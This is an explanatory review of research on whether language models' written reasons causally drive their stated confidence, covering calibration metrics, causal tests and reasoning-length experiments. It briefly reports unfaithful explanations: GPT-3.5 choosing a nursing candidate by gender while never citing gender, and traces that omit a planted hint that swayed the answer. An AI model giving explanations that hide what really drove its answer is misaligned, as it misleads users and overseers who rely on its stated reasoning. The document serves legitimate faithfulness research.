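# Do a language model's stated reasons determine its stated confidence?

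## What it means for reasons to determine confidence

A large language model can answer a question, give reasons for the answer, and estimate how likely the answer is to be correct. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. The model writes that Sydney and Melbourne competed to be the capital, that the new federal parliament chose a site between them, and that the answer is therefore Canberra. It adds "90% confident". A reader will tend to assume the 90% reflects the strength of this argument. That is true only if the model would have given a different number with weaker reasons or none. Readers can't tell from the reply alone whether it would have.

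Research on this question grew out of earlier work on self-assessment and on explanations. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, 2022) had models propose answers and then assign a probability to each answer being true, and found the probabilities informative. Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that a model's explanation can leave out what actually swayed the answer, such as a suggestion from the user (recounted in Matton, Ness and colleagues, *Walk the Talk?*, 2025). Lanham, Chen and colleagues (*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2023) cut a model's reasoning short or planted mistakes in it, and found that on some tasks the answer hardly ever changed. The work on explanations concerned what drives a model's answer. Its confidence has more possible sources, because the answer itself is one of them.

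### Four quantities researchers call confidence

*Stated reasons* are the case a model gives for its answer in text a reader can see. They may appear in the *reasoning trace*, the text a model writes while working on a question, before it answers (papers also call this the chain of thought), or in an explanation after the answer. *Stated confidence* is the number or phrase a model writes to say how likely its answer is to be correct, like the 90% above. Papers usually call it verbal or verbalized confidence. A model produces it like any other text, and it may not match other quantities called confidence.

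One of those is the *answer probability*. A model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Researchers can read off the probability of the answer without asking the model anything. For multiple-choice questions, Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA*, take the probability of the chosen option's label and divide it by the total for all the labels. If label B gets 0.72 and the other labels get 0.08 between them, the answer probability is 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.9. Longer answers need some other rule. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) averages over the answer's tokens:

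c = (1/T) · Σ p(y_t | y_<t, x)

Here T is the number of tokens in the answer, x is the input, and each term is the probability of one token given everything before it. This average can be higher than the probability of the whole answer. If the first of two tokens has probability 0.5 and the second has probability 1, the average is 0.75, but the model has only a 0.5 probability of producing that answer.

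Kadavath and colleagues used a hybrid method that later papers often borrow. They showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and measured the probability it assigned to "True", which they called P(True). This is a self-assessment, but the model never writes it as a number.

The last quantity is *agreement between repeated samples*. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, asked a model the same question 20 more times and counted the answers that contradicted the first one. Five contradictions out of 20 give a confidence of 0.75. They then compared this figure with how decisively the model had worded its first answer.

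The four can disagree on a single question. *Knowing Without Naming* (2026) compared several signals on the same items, including the spread of sampled answers, P(True) and a stated rating from 0 to 100. The stated rating did no better than chance, but the model had to give it before trying to answer, while the other two signals were based on answers. Even so, a finding about answer probability doesn't necessarily apply to the number a user sees.

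### Measuring whether the number is accurate

A model has good *calibration* if its confidence agrees with its accuracy over many answers, so that it gets 70% of its "70% confident" answers right. The usual summary is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026), in *CALIBER*, give the standard formula, which sorts n answers into groups B_m of similar confidence:

ECE = Σ (|B_m| / n) · |accuracy(B_m) − confidence(B_m)|

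If a model gives ten answers 90% confidence and gets seven right, and gives ten others 60% and gets five right, the gaps between its confidence and its accuracy are 0.20 and 0.10. Each group holds half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15. A lower ECE is better. Papers group answers differently. Kadavath and colleagues put an equal number of predictions in each of ten groups, while Xiong and colleagues divide the confidence scale into ten ranges of equal width, so a small difference in ECE between two papers may come only from the grouping.

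A useless confidence signal can also have an excellent ECE. Had the model in the example attached 60% to all 20 answers, its ECE would be zero, because it got 12 of the 20 right. Finlay and colleagues make this point and also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The flat 60% scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The original mixture of 90s and 60s scores about 0.60, so it carries a little information about which answers to doubt. Many papers add the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), which reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Lower is better, and the flat 60% scores slightly better than the mixture (0.24 against 0.255) despite being uninformative.

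All of these measures compare confidence with correctness, and none of them involves the stated reasons. A model could score perfectly on every one even if its stated confidence had nothing to do with the reasons it gave.

### What the order of the text does and doesn't settle

The Canberra reply gives its reasons before its number, but because of how these networks process text, that order doesn't show that the reasons led to the number.

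For every token, a network computes a long list of numbers, the *activation*, and revises it in a series of layers. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has about sixty layers. In each layer, an operation called *attention* lets the computation at one token use information from the activations at other tokens, but only those earlier in the text. When the model is about to write "90", the question, the argument and the word "Canberra" all come before it, so the model can use information from any of them directly. The number may therefore depend on the argument, or only on the question. Lanham and colleagues make the same point about answers, writing that "this sequential relationship does not imply a causal one."

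If a model writes "90%" before explaining itself, the wording of the explanation played no part in producing the number, so it matters when a researcher asks for confidence. Finlay and colleagues train a model to write one confidence before its reasoning and another after its answer. They define the first as P(correct | question), the chance that the model will solve the problem at all, and the second as P(correct | question, trace, answer), the chance that this particular answer is right. These definitions describe what a good estimate would take into account at each point. An experiment is needed to find out whether the trace affects the model's actual number.

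### The paths from question to confidence

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes four possible causal structures linking instruction, reasoning and answer. In a *causal chain*, the instruction produces the reasoning and the reasoning produces the answer. In a *common cause* structure, the instruction produces both separately, and the reasoning is commentary on an answer the model would have given anyway. In *full connection*, the instruction affects both the reasoning and the answer, and the reasoning also affects the answer. The network's design permits all of these effects. In *isolation*, neither the instruction nor the reasoning affects the answer.

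To tell the causal structures apart, Bao and colleagues either replaced the digits in the reasoning with random ones and kept the instruction the same, or kept the reasoning and added a remark to the instruction saying that a particular answer was correct. The structure depended on the task even within one model: random digits barely affected GPT-3.5's accuracy at addition but cut it from 74% to 2% on school word problems. Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation or Causation*, extended the method to models trained to reason at length, and found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers moves them towards the causal chain. Both papers draw an arrow only where an effect is statistically significant, so a weak influence may be recorded as none.

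Adding confidence to the picture gives four items: question (Q), reasons (R), answer (A) and confidence (C). Arrows can run into C from each of the other three. There is also a roundabout route, R → A → C, in which the reasons affect the number only by changing the answer. Suppose an experimenter rewrites the argument to favour Sydney, and the model now answers "Sydney, 60% confident". The number has moved, but it is now a number about a different claim. So it helps to separate the total effect of the reasons, with the answer free to change, from their direct effect, with the answer held in place:

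direct effect = E[C | Q, A, do(R = r′)] − E[C | Q, A, do(R = r)]

E is an average over repeated runs, and "do" means that the experimenter inserts the reasons instead of letting the model write them. If the average confidence is 90 with the original reasons r and 70 with the substitute r′, the direct effect is −20 points. The experimenter has to insert the reasons because a hard question tends to produce both a weak argument and low confidence. Comparing replies that the model wrote with strong reasons to those it wrote with weak ones would therefore mix the effect of the reasons with the effect of the question's difficulty.

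### Three hypotheses

One possibility, which most readers assume, is that the model *bases its stated confidence on its stated reasons*. When it writes the confidence number, it uses what the argument contains, such as a check that succeeded, a hedge, or a step that doesn't follow.

The *common source* hypothesis is that the network forms some assessment of whether it has the answer before it writes any reasons, and that this assessment shapes both the reasons and the number. A strong assessment produces a firm argument and a high number, which match even though neither depends on the other. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes when the network computes confidence from what that confidence represents. The network might compute confidence only when the prompt calls for it, or compute it along with the answer and store it for later. The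 assessment might be a readout of the signal that selected the answer (a *first-order* account), or a further evaluation of the answer that could register an error after the model has committed to it (a *second-order* account). The paper finds evidence of a stored assessment at the first token after the answer. That fits a common source but doesn't establish one for a model that reasons first, because the model has already written its reasons by then and they could have influenced the assessment. In the main experiments, the model was told to skip the reasoning.

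The number may also follow *familiarity or habit*. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, cite the psychologist Koriat's account of memory, on which people infer their sense of knowing something from whatever cues come to mind, not by inspecting their memory directly. A model's number might likewise depend on how familiar the question is. Kadavath and colleagues raised a related worry about a classifier they had trained to predict which questions a model could answer. It might be learning how hard questions are in general, not anything specific to that model. Familiarity with the question can't explain every case, because Fu and colleagues found that a model's judgement of whether it could solve a maths problem shifted as more of its own solution became available to it. However, they measured the probability of "Yes" against "No", not a number the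 model wrote.

A model may write high numbers out of habit, because high numbers usually follow a request for confidence in its training text. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, estimated which training examples most influenced a stated confidence. For OLMo2-13B, texts resembling the confidence request and the number had more influence than texts about the subject of the question. The reverse was true for the smaller OLMo2-7B, and Xia and colleagues call individual influence estimates noisy, so this is a hint at most. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced inflated confidence in two small models to a compact set of components, which were largely the same across sets of questions. This is consistent with either a fixed upward bias or a general-purpose mechanism that carries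 a different value for each question. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that confidence is higher when an answer appears as the model's own than when the user supplies it. This is perhaps stronger evidence, because the difference is hard to explain by the merits of the answer.

The hypotheses can all be partly true. A model might start from a habitual confidence of 85 and lower it when its trace contains an obvious doubt. But in pure form the hypotheses make different predictions, which the table illustrates for the Canberra question with invented numbers.

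| What the experimenter does | Read from reasons | Common source | Familiarity | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the text alone | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Puts weak reasons in place of good ones, keeps "Canberra" | 60 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Deletes the reasons, keeps "Canberra" | 70 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Deletes the reasons, changes the answer to "Sydney" | 70 | 25 | 90 | 90 |
| Puts the question in rare wording, keeps reasons and answer | 90 | 90 | 65 | 90 |

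Weakening or deleting the reasons tests whether the model bases its confidence on them. If the stated confidence stays at 90, that is evidence against this hypothesis, but it doesn't help us choose among the other explanations. Changing the answer tests whether the reasons and the confidence both come from the same assessment of the answer, because an assessment that favours Canberra should count against Sydney. Rewording the question tests whether the confidence comes from familiarity with the wording.

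In a real experiment, unlike in the table, deleting an argument also makes the text shorter and stranger, and the model may react to the strangeness. Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, faced this problem when they removed words that a model had named as important to its decision. They replaced the words with a "redacted" marker to keep the sentences grammatical, and asked the question again in a fresh session so the earlier conversation could not influence the result.

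### Coherence and dependence

A model's stated reasons and confidence are *coherent* if the reasons, judged as text, support that level of confidence. The confidence *depends* on the reasons if changing the reasons would change the confidence. Careful reading is enough to check coherence but not to establish dependence, which is a causal claim.

This distinction comes from one in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) between plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the process behind the model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that human judges can only measure plausibility, since anyone who already understood the process wouldn't need the explanation. An experiment by Matton and colleagues illustrates the difference. They asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates was better qualified for a nursing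 job, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 trials it chose the woman 74% of the time, and its explanations cited traits, skills and age. When they swapped the genders and changed nothing else, the model chose the other candidate, who was now the woman, 70% of the time. Any one of the explanations would have seemed sensible on its own, but none in either version mentioned gender.

A model's confidence can also fail to match its argument, and researchers can measure this kind of incoherence. Xiong and colleagues have a second language model score how well an argument supports the chosen answer, without telling it which answer is correct, and take the average gap between that score and the answer's probability. In one of their examples, the model chooses the correct answer, "swallow", with near-total confidence, but claims in its argument that bats lay eggs. A small average gap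 would mean that confidence and argument match, but not that one produced the other.

It is also not enough for a model's stated confidence to depend on its reasons. The confidence might rise whenever the argument is longer or uses more technical vocabulary, regardless of the argument's merits. A reader would then be wrong to treat it as a judgement of the reasons.

An explanation can also be faithful without the stated confidence depending on it. Matton and colleagues define an explanation as faithful if it mentions the features of the question that really influenced the answer. An explanation written after the decision can do that accurately without having any influence itself. Lanham and colleagues likewise note that reasoning produced after the conclusion is settled may still be faithful. On the common source hypothesis, the stated reasons might accurately report what the assessment rested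 on, but editing them would not change the stated confidence.

Jacovi and Goldberg also objected to treating faithfulness as all or nothing, because every method would then fail on a single counterexample. Dependence is also a matter of degree. A fall in confidence from 90 to 85 and a fall from 90 to 40 both show dependence, but they would justify very different degrees of reliance on the argument.

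### Confidence in an answer and the quality of an argument

A model can reasonably stay confident in an answer after reading a bad argument for it. Suppose a person has known for years that Canberra is the capital of Australia, then reads an argument that it must be the capital because it is the country's largest city. The premise is false, but the person's confidence should barely change, because it never depended on that premise.

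A flawed argument can still be a reason to lower confidence, even if the answer doesn't rest on the faulty step, because the flaw may be a sign of confusion. Suppose memory alone makes the answer 90% likely, which is odds of 9 to 1. If flawed arguments are equally common with right and wrong answers, seeing one doesn't change the odds. If they are twice as common with wrong answers, the odds drop to 4.5 to 1, or about 82%.

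An error in the argument matters more when the argument is the only support for the answer. Suppose someone multiplies 17 by 24 on paper, gets 340 for 17 × 20, mistakenly writes 58 for 17 × 4, and arrives at 398. If they notice the mistake, they should no longer have any confidence in 398. Planting errors in a model's reasons is therefore most informative on questions the model can't answer without the working. On the Canberra question, a model could reasonably stay at 90% because its answer has other support.

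An error that an experimenter planted does not come from the model's confusion, so strictly it shouldn't count as evidence of confusion. But Kadavath and colleagues noted that a model in their set-up had no way to tell its own tokens from tokens someone else had supplied. A model in that position could reasonably lower its stated confidence after a planted error, just as it might after one of its own.

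The kind of confidence a reader should want also depends on how they will use it. Xiong and colleagues train models with a penalty for confidence that exceeds the support in the argument, whether or not the answer is right. A model that gives high confidence to the correct answer, "swallow", but makes a false claim about bats in its argument is penalized. Someone who only wants to know how often such answers are correct would have no use for this penalty, because it lowers confidence in a correct answer. A doctor who can check only the written argument might well prefer it.

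## Compare confidence with and without the reasoning

The simplest way to find out whether reasoning affects a model's stated confidence is to ask for its confidence with and without the reasoning. An experimenter can keep the question the same and ask for the model's confidence before it starts work and again after it answers, or let it reason for 100 tokens on one run and 1,000 on the next. The experimenter then compares average confidence, calibration and AUROC across the conditions.

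Average confidence, AUROC and calibration can change separately. If reasoning adds ten points to every confidence score, average confidence rises but AUROC doesn't change, because the ranking of the answers stays the same. If reasoning lowers confidence only in wrong answers, AUROC rises. If the model states 90 for every answer both with and without reasoning, its confidence hasn't changed, but calibration may still improve because reasoning makes more of the answers right.

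The comparison measures the total effect of reasoning, because the answer is free to change too.

### Why answer probability is the wrong score

Many experiments on reasoning and confidence measure answer probability, which is hard to interpret when the model reasons first. If the reasoning ends with "so the screw is 3 inches long", the probability of "3" as the answer will be close to 1 whether or not the measurement was right, because almost any competent text predictor would repeat the answer just stated.

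Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call this *implicit answer conditioning*. They studied vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt together, and compared the same models with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They define the shift that reasoning causes as

Δs = s(ŷ | x, r) − s(ŷ | x)

where s is a score computed from answer probability, ŷ is the model's answer, x is the input and r is the trace. If reasoning supplied real evidence, the shift should be larger for correct answers than for wrong ones. Welch and colleagues found that it was about the same for both.

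The score therefore became worse at picking out errors, even where reasoning made the model more accurate. Welch and colleagues measured this with the *prediction rejection ratio*, which is 1 if discarding the least confident answers first removes errors as efficiently as possible, and 0 if it does no better than discarding at random. On a set of visual maths problems, reasoning raised the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B from 64% to 70%, but the ratio for answer probability fell from 0.43 to 0.22. The ratio for agreement between ten sampled answers rose from 0.35 to 0.68. Each sample starts a new reasoning trace, so an unsure model can reach a different conclusion.

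To test the explanation, Welch and colleagues took finished traces for about 3,900 questions where the trace mentioned the final answer, masked every mention, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The rejection ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the model's 0.50 without reasoning. Masking an equal number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. This is good evidence that the mentions were inflating the answer's probability, because the answers, and so the accuracy, were identical in all three versions. The result was less clear on the maths problems, where random masking did a lot of damage, perhaps because it removed steps the calculation needed.

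This problem should affect a written "90%" less, because a trace usually contains the answer but not the confidence. Welch and colleagues included a self-assessment and found no systematic inflation in it. But they measured it as the probability of "yes" when the model was asked if it was confident, and the prompt contained the question, image and answer without the original trace. In the reasoning condition, the model wrote a new trace about its confidence. So we can't tell from this result how the original reasoning would have affected a written number.

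We also can't assume that a model's written confidence follows the probability it gives its answer. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked 30 open models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on eight classification tasks, and compared each rating with the probability of the chosen option. Across individual questions, the correlation averaged 0.135, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. When they first averaged each model's scores on each task, the correlation was 0.48. Much of that correlation arises because models trained to follow instructions tend to score higher on both measures than models trained only to predict text. Among the instruction-trained models alone, the correlation between averages was about zero.

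Part of the reason is that the scores bunch together. If a model rates nearly every answer 9 and gives nearly every chosen option a probability close to 1, there is little variation to correlate. A weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that the two scores have separate origins. However, Zhang and colleagues also found that criticism, praise and even irrelevant text at the start of the prompt raised the written rating and weakened its relationship with answer probability. Because things that have no bearing on the answer affect the written rating, an experiment on stated confidence has to record that rating itself.

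### What an ideal model would do

Confidence before reasoning and confidence after it are estimates of different things, so a change between them isn't necessarily a correction. In symbols, the two estimates that Finlay and colleagues distinguish are

p_before = P(c = 1 | x)

p_after = P(c = 1 | x, z, ŷ)

where c is 1 if the answer is correct, x is the question, z the trace and ŷ the answer.

Probability theory links them. If we average p_after over all the traces and answers the model might produce for a question, we must get p_before:

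E[p_after | x] = p_before

If a model solves a question on six attempts out of ten, its ideal confidence before reasoning is 60%. If the reasoning trace gives no information about whether an attempt succeeded, the ideal confidence afterwards is still 60% every time. If the trace is informative, the model might give 80% to half its attempts and 40% to the other half, which also averages 60%. Informative reasoning spreads out an ideal model's confidence without changing the average. If a real model's average confidence changes, its estimates were wrong before the reasoning, after it, or both.

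In *CALIBER*, Finlay and colleagues reward a model for matching each number to its own target. The target for the first number is the share of correct answers among N attempts at the question:

p̂(x) = (1/N) · Σ c_j

The target for the second is c_i, which is 1 if that attempt was right and 0 if it was wrong. After this training, they compared the two numbers on correct and incorrect answers. The table gives the averages for models with 7 and 30 billion parameters, on maths problems like those in the training data and on two sets of factual questions.

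| Model and questions | Right answers, before → after | Wrong answers, before → after | Gap between right and wrong, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, maths | 78.5% → 83.5% | 62.6% → 54.5% | 15.9 → 29.0 points |
| 30B, maths | 93.6% → 86.8% | 91.2% → 64.6% | 2.4 → 22.2 points |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 64.1% → 81.3% | 51.4% → 54.0% | 12.7 → 27.3 points |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 89.9% → 79.7% | 88.5% → 52.5% | 1.4 → 27.2 points |
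| 30B, SimpleQA | 87.8% → 53.4% | 87.6% → 44.3% | 0.2 → 9.1 points |

The gap widens in every row, so the second number is a better guide to whether the answer is right. The larger model's first number is almost useless because it stays around 90% both on maths, where the model gets 82% right, and on SimpleQA, where it gets about 5% right. On maths, its average confidence fell from about 93% on the first request to 83% on the second, so the second request corrected an overestimate as well as spreading the confidence values out.

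The distinction between the two estimates also matters in practice. When Finlay and colleagues swapped the targets, so that each number trained on the other's, the ECE of the final number got worse on all three sets of questions outside the training topic. For the 30B model on TriviaQA it rose from 0.111 to 0.256. (On the maths questions the smaller model did very slightly better with the targets swapped.)

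In some cases, the model's confidence seems to respond to its reasoning. In one problem, 196 people have caught flu after two rounds of infection, and the model has to find how many people each person infected per round (the answer is 13). Its initial confidence was 80%. In its trace, it set up the wrong equation and got 13.5, although the problem called for a whole number. It then tried 13 and 14, found that neither satisfied the equation, and settled on 14 anyway. Its confidence afterwards was 30%.

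The failed check may have caused the drop in confidence, but the model had gained an answer as well as a trace since giving the first number. It might have given 14 a low rating even without seeing the trace.

### Before and after answering

Finlay and colleagues trained their models to give both numbers. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, ran a similar comparison on models without such training: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models of up to 32 billion parameters. Kale first showed each model a problem in factual recall, logic or maths, told the model not to solve it, and asked for the chance that it would succeed. After the model answered, Kale told it that it had already answered and asked for the probability that its answer was correct.

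Confidence was usually more informative after the answer than before it. For the open models, AUROC rose in all fifteen combinations of model and subject, but only by 0.02 to 0.08, and most of the scores after the answer were still below 0.70.

The largest average gain in AUROC was for the two closed models on maths, from 0.61 to 0.77, and nearly all of it came from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which rose from 0.50, no better than guessing, to 0.79. GPT-5.4 rose from 0.72 to 0.75, a change smaller than the variation between runs. On logic problems, Claude's AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.70, although its ECE improved from 0.34 to 0.27. The evidence that working through a maths problem greatly improves the self-assessment of leading models therefore comes from only one model on one subject.

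Kale also asked how much of the later information was available from the start. In the open models, Kale trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict from a network's activations whether its answer is correct. Probes on activations from after the answer did better than probes on activations from before it. Kale then trained a new predictor that used only the earlier activations, but gave it the later probe's output as its target:

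loss = Σ (ĉ_i − t_i)²

Here t_i is the later probe's confidence on question i and ĉ_i is the new predictor's estimate. Kale calls this *future confidence distillation*. On factual questions, the AUROC was 0.696 for the original early probe, 0.731 for the distilled predictor and 0.756 for the later probe. On maths, the figures were 0.634, 0.652 and 0.668.

The distilled predictor had no access to the answer or anything the model wrote before it. Its improvement over the early probe must therefore come from information that was in the activations before the model began writing, and that the early probe, trained on right-or-wrong labels, failed to extract. So even when confidence improves after an answer, we can't attribute all of the improvement to what the model wrote. This fits the common source hypothesis, in which the network forms some assessment early on. But the probes only show what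 a classifier can extract from the activations, not that the model uses the same information when it writes a percentage.

### Making the model reason for longer

The best evidence that reasoning informs stated confidence comes from experiments that control the amount of reasoning. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, used a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on reasoning traces from its larger R1 model. They gave it 270 questions, mostly trivia and maths, and set a budget of reasoning tokens for each run. If the model tried to finish early, they appended "Wait," to make it continue. When it reached the budget, they cut off the trace and asked for an answer and a confidence.

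Without reasoning, the model's stated confidence separated correct answers from wrong ones barely better than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.56. With a few hundred tokens of reasoning, the AUROC rose to 0.80. Confidence in correct answers stayed around 95%, while confidence in wrong answers fell to about 80%, so the model was still overconfident about its errors.

Accuracy rose over the same range from 41% to 63%, which complicates the comparison. The factual questions are more useful here because about 220 tokens of reasoning hardly changed accuracy on them (51% to 53%), but raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. A model usually can't work out a publication date by reasoning, but reasoning can apparently reveal whether it recalls several candidate dates or only one.

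Roughly speaking, Podolak and Verma think a long trace does within one reply what repeated sampling does across many, bringing up alternatives that the final percentage summarises. They compare stated confidence with *semantic entropy*, which they calculated by sampling ten short answers, grouping those with the same meaning and measuring how widely the answers were spread over the groups. The ten answers took about as many tokens as the 220-token trace. On factual questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.84 for confidence stated after the trace.

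*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit across more models. The researchers compared six reasoning models, which developers train to write long traces, with non-reasoning counterparts on six datasets. The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 combinations. The researchers attribute this to *slow thinking*, which includes habits such as exploring another approach or backtracking. To test this, they tracked calibration through the trace and found that it improved steadily for reasoning models but not for the others. When they removed the slow-thinking behaviours from the traces, calibration dropped significantly. When they gave non-reasoning models examples of slow thinking to imitate, calibration improved without any further training.

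These ablations make it hard to argue that the benefit is just a side effect of how developers train reasoning models. The removal test is the most relevant to whether confidence depends on the reasons, because it changes their content. But calibration depends on both confidence and accuracy, so it can get worse when either one changes. To show that the stated confidence depends directly on the slow thinking, the experiment also has to keep the answers the same.

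How much this matters is clear from Zeng, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Out Loud*. They compared models with different training, all of which they prompted to reason step by step. On competition maths, an ordinary instruction-trained Qwen model had an accuracy of 9.7% and an ECE of 0.752. The version trained on DeepSeek's reasoning traces, the same model that Podolak and Verma used, had an accuracy of 65.7% and an ECE of 0.240. That looks like a big improvement in self-assessment. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, however, its ECE is simply its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption the first model's average confidence was about 85% and the second's about 90%. The second model was, if anything, more confident, and most of the gain in calibration came from getting more answers right. (AUROC did rise, from 0.70 to 0.81, so the numbers also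 became somewhat better at separating right answers from wrong ones.)

On factual questions, where reasoning did little to improve accuracy, the smaller reasoning models were worse calibrated. Zeng and colleagues looked at questions that both a 14-billion-parameter instruction-trained model and its reasoning counterpart had attempted. Accuracy was 12.5% for the instruction-trained model and 10.5% for the reasoning model, and ECE was 0.598 and 0.692. DeepSeek's full-size R1 model, however, was better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart on such questions. The smaller models' result is in some tension with the large gain that Podolak and Verma saw on factual questions. But Podolak and Verma compared one model with itself at several lengths of reasoning, while Zeng and colleagues compared models with different training. The metrics also differ, since general overconfidence raises ECE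 but doesn't affect AUROC.

Zeng and colleagues also found that longer traces on science questions came with lower stated confidence and lower accuracy, most noticeably in DeepSeek-R1. Welch and colleagues found the same relationship between length and confidence in vision-language models after controlling for whether the answer was right. Harder questions may lead to both longer traces and lower confidence, so these results don't show that length lowers confidence. Podolak and Verma avoid this problem by setting the length themselves and asking the same questions at each length.

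### Following confidence along the trace

Instead of comparing two endpoints, an experimenter can stop the trace after each step and measure confidence there. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, did this for multiple-choice questions in commonsense, analytical reasoning and graduate-level science. Most were *soft-reasoning* tasks, on which earlier work had found that writing out the reasoning gives little or no gain in accuracy. For a trace with steps r_1 to r_N, they computed

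c_i = C(A_f | P, r_1, …, r_i)

where P is the prompt, A_f is the answer the model eventually gives, and C is the probability of that answer among the options. If the trace merely justifies a decision the model has already made, the sequence c_0, c_1, …, c_N should be high and flat from the start.

For instruction-trained models, the probability of the final answer stayed mostly flat during reasoning, except on the hardest questions. Their answers with and without reasoning differed in 25% of cases. For models trained by reinforcement learning to reason, the answers differed in 24% of cases, and the probability trajectories were mixed. For models trained on another model's traces (*distilled* models), the answers differed in 65% of cases, and the probability of the final answer rose as they reasoned, often sharply at the last step.

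Podolak and Verma's experiment used a distilled model that Lewis-Lim and colleagues also tested. If distilled models rely unusually heavily on their traces, the increase in AUROC from 0.56 to 0.80 may be larger than it would be for other kinds of model.

The late rise is harder to interpret. Lewis-Lim and colleagues take it to suggest that the model needed the whole trace to reach its answer, but implicit answer conditioning would produce the same jump, because the conclusion also tends to appear in the last step. A rise is also partly built into the measurement, which tracks the model's final answer. Whenever the model changes its answer, the final one starts out less probable than another option and ends up more probable. Masking the conclusion in the last step would deal with the first problem, and plotting the probability of the initial answer alongside that of the final one would help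 with the second.

A flat trajectory doesn't show that a trace misstates the reasons for an answer, either. Lewis-Lim and colleagues added hints to some prompts, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, and examined cases where the model switched to the suggested answer. In the reinforcement-trained models, the probability of that answer was high from the start and stayed high, even when the trace acknowledged relying on the hint. Those traces reported a real influence but added little to the probability themselves. In some distilled models, the probability rose during traces that never acknowledged the hint, so these traces moved the model towards the answer but left out a reason for the move.

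These trajectories all track answer probability. The same procedure works for written confidence if the experimenter stops the trace at each step and asks for a percentage. Yoon and colleagues' finding that calibration improves as a trace unfolds is closer to what we need, but calibration measures how well confidence matches accuracy, so it can improve because the answers get better, even if the written confidence doesn't change.

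### Can a reader recover the number from the trace?

Podolak and Verma went on to ask whether the trace contains everything that goes into the stated confidence. They gave the DeepSeek model's traces to a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, which had no access to the first model's activations. The reader listed the candidate answers in a trace and then predicted which one the writer would choose. Podolak and Verma took its probabilities for the candidates and computed their entropy:

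H = −Σ p(i) · log p(i)

Entropy is low when the reader assigns nearly all the probability to one answer and high when it spreads the probability over several. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, the reader's entropy detected wrong answers almost as well as the model's own stated confidence (AUROC 0.841 against 0.851). The two scores were only weakly related when the reader had no reasoning to read, and their agreement grew with the length of the trace. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no directly accessible sense of its own uncertainty and has to produce the evidence by writing.

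The reader's entropy and the model's stated confidence agree less closely than the two AUROC figures suggest. The correlation between them was 0.57 in size, so the two often ranked questions differently. Equal AUROC is compatible with even less agreement. Suppose a model gives two right answers, R1 and R2, and two wrong ones, W1 and W2. One score ranks them R1, W1, R2, W2 from most to least confident, and another ranks them R2, W2, R1, W1. Both have an AUROC of 0.75, because each puts a right answer above a wrong one in three of the four possible pairs, but the rank correlation between them is −0.6. The reader coming close to the model's reliability therefore doesn't show that it could predict the number the model would write.

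Two details of the set-up may also have helped the reader. First, the prompt for listing candidates required the list to include the correct answer. This added nothing when the model had answered correctly, but it could add an option when the model was wrong, which tends to raise entropy. Second, the original prompt instructed the DeepSeek model to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned. In one sample trace, the model writes that its confidence is high, then answers "95%". Such a trace contains a draft of the confidence figure, much as other traces contain a draft of the answer. The final percentage might then depend on that draft and very little on the considerations around it.

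The main difficulty would remain even if a reader could predict the stated confidence exactly from the trace. That would show that the trace contains enough information to determine the number, but not that the model got the number from the trace. On the common source hypothesis, a reader could infer a low number from a hesitant trace, even though deleting the hesitation wouldn't change the number. Similarly, a doctor can often infer a fever from a patient's rash, but covering the rash won't lower the fever.

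A low AUROC without reasoning shows that the model's stated confidence wasn't useful under those conditions, but its activations may still have contained relevant information that it didn't express. Kale's probes provide some evidence for this. They recovered information about correctness from activations before the model had written any answer, in several models though not in the one Podolak and Verma used.

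### Controls that separate the explanations

The most basic control is to keep the answer the same with and without the reasoning. Otherwise, AUROC can rise a lot even if reasoning has no effect on confidence. Suppose a model gives four questions confidences of 90, 90, 60 and 60, and gets one of each pair right. Its AUROC is 0.5. If reasoning then corrects the wrong answer rated at 90 and all four confidences stay the same, the AUROC rises to 0.83.

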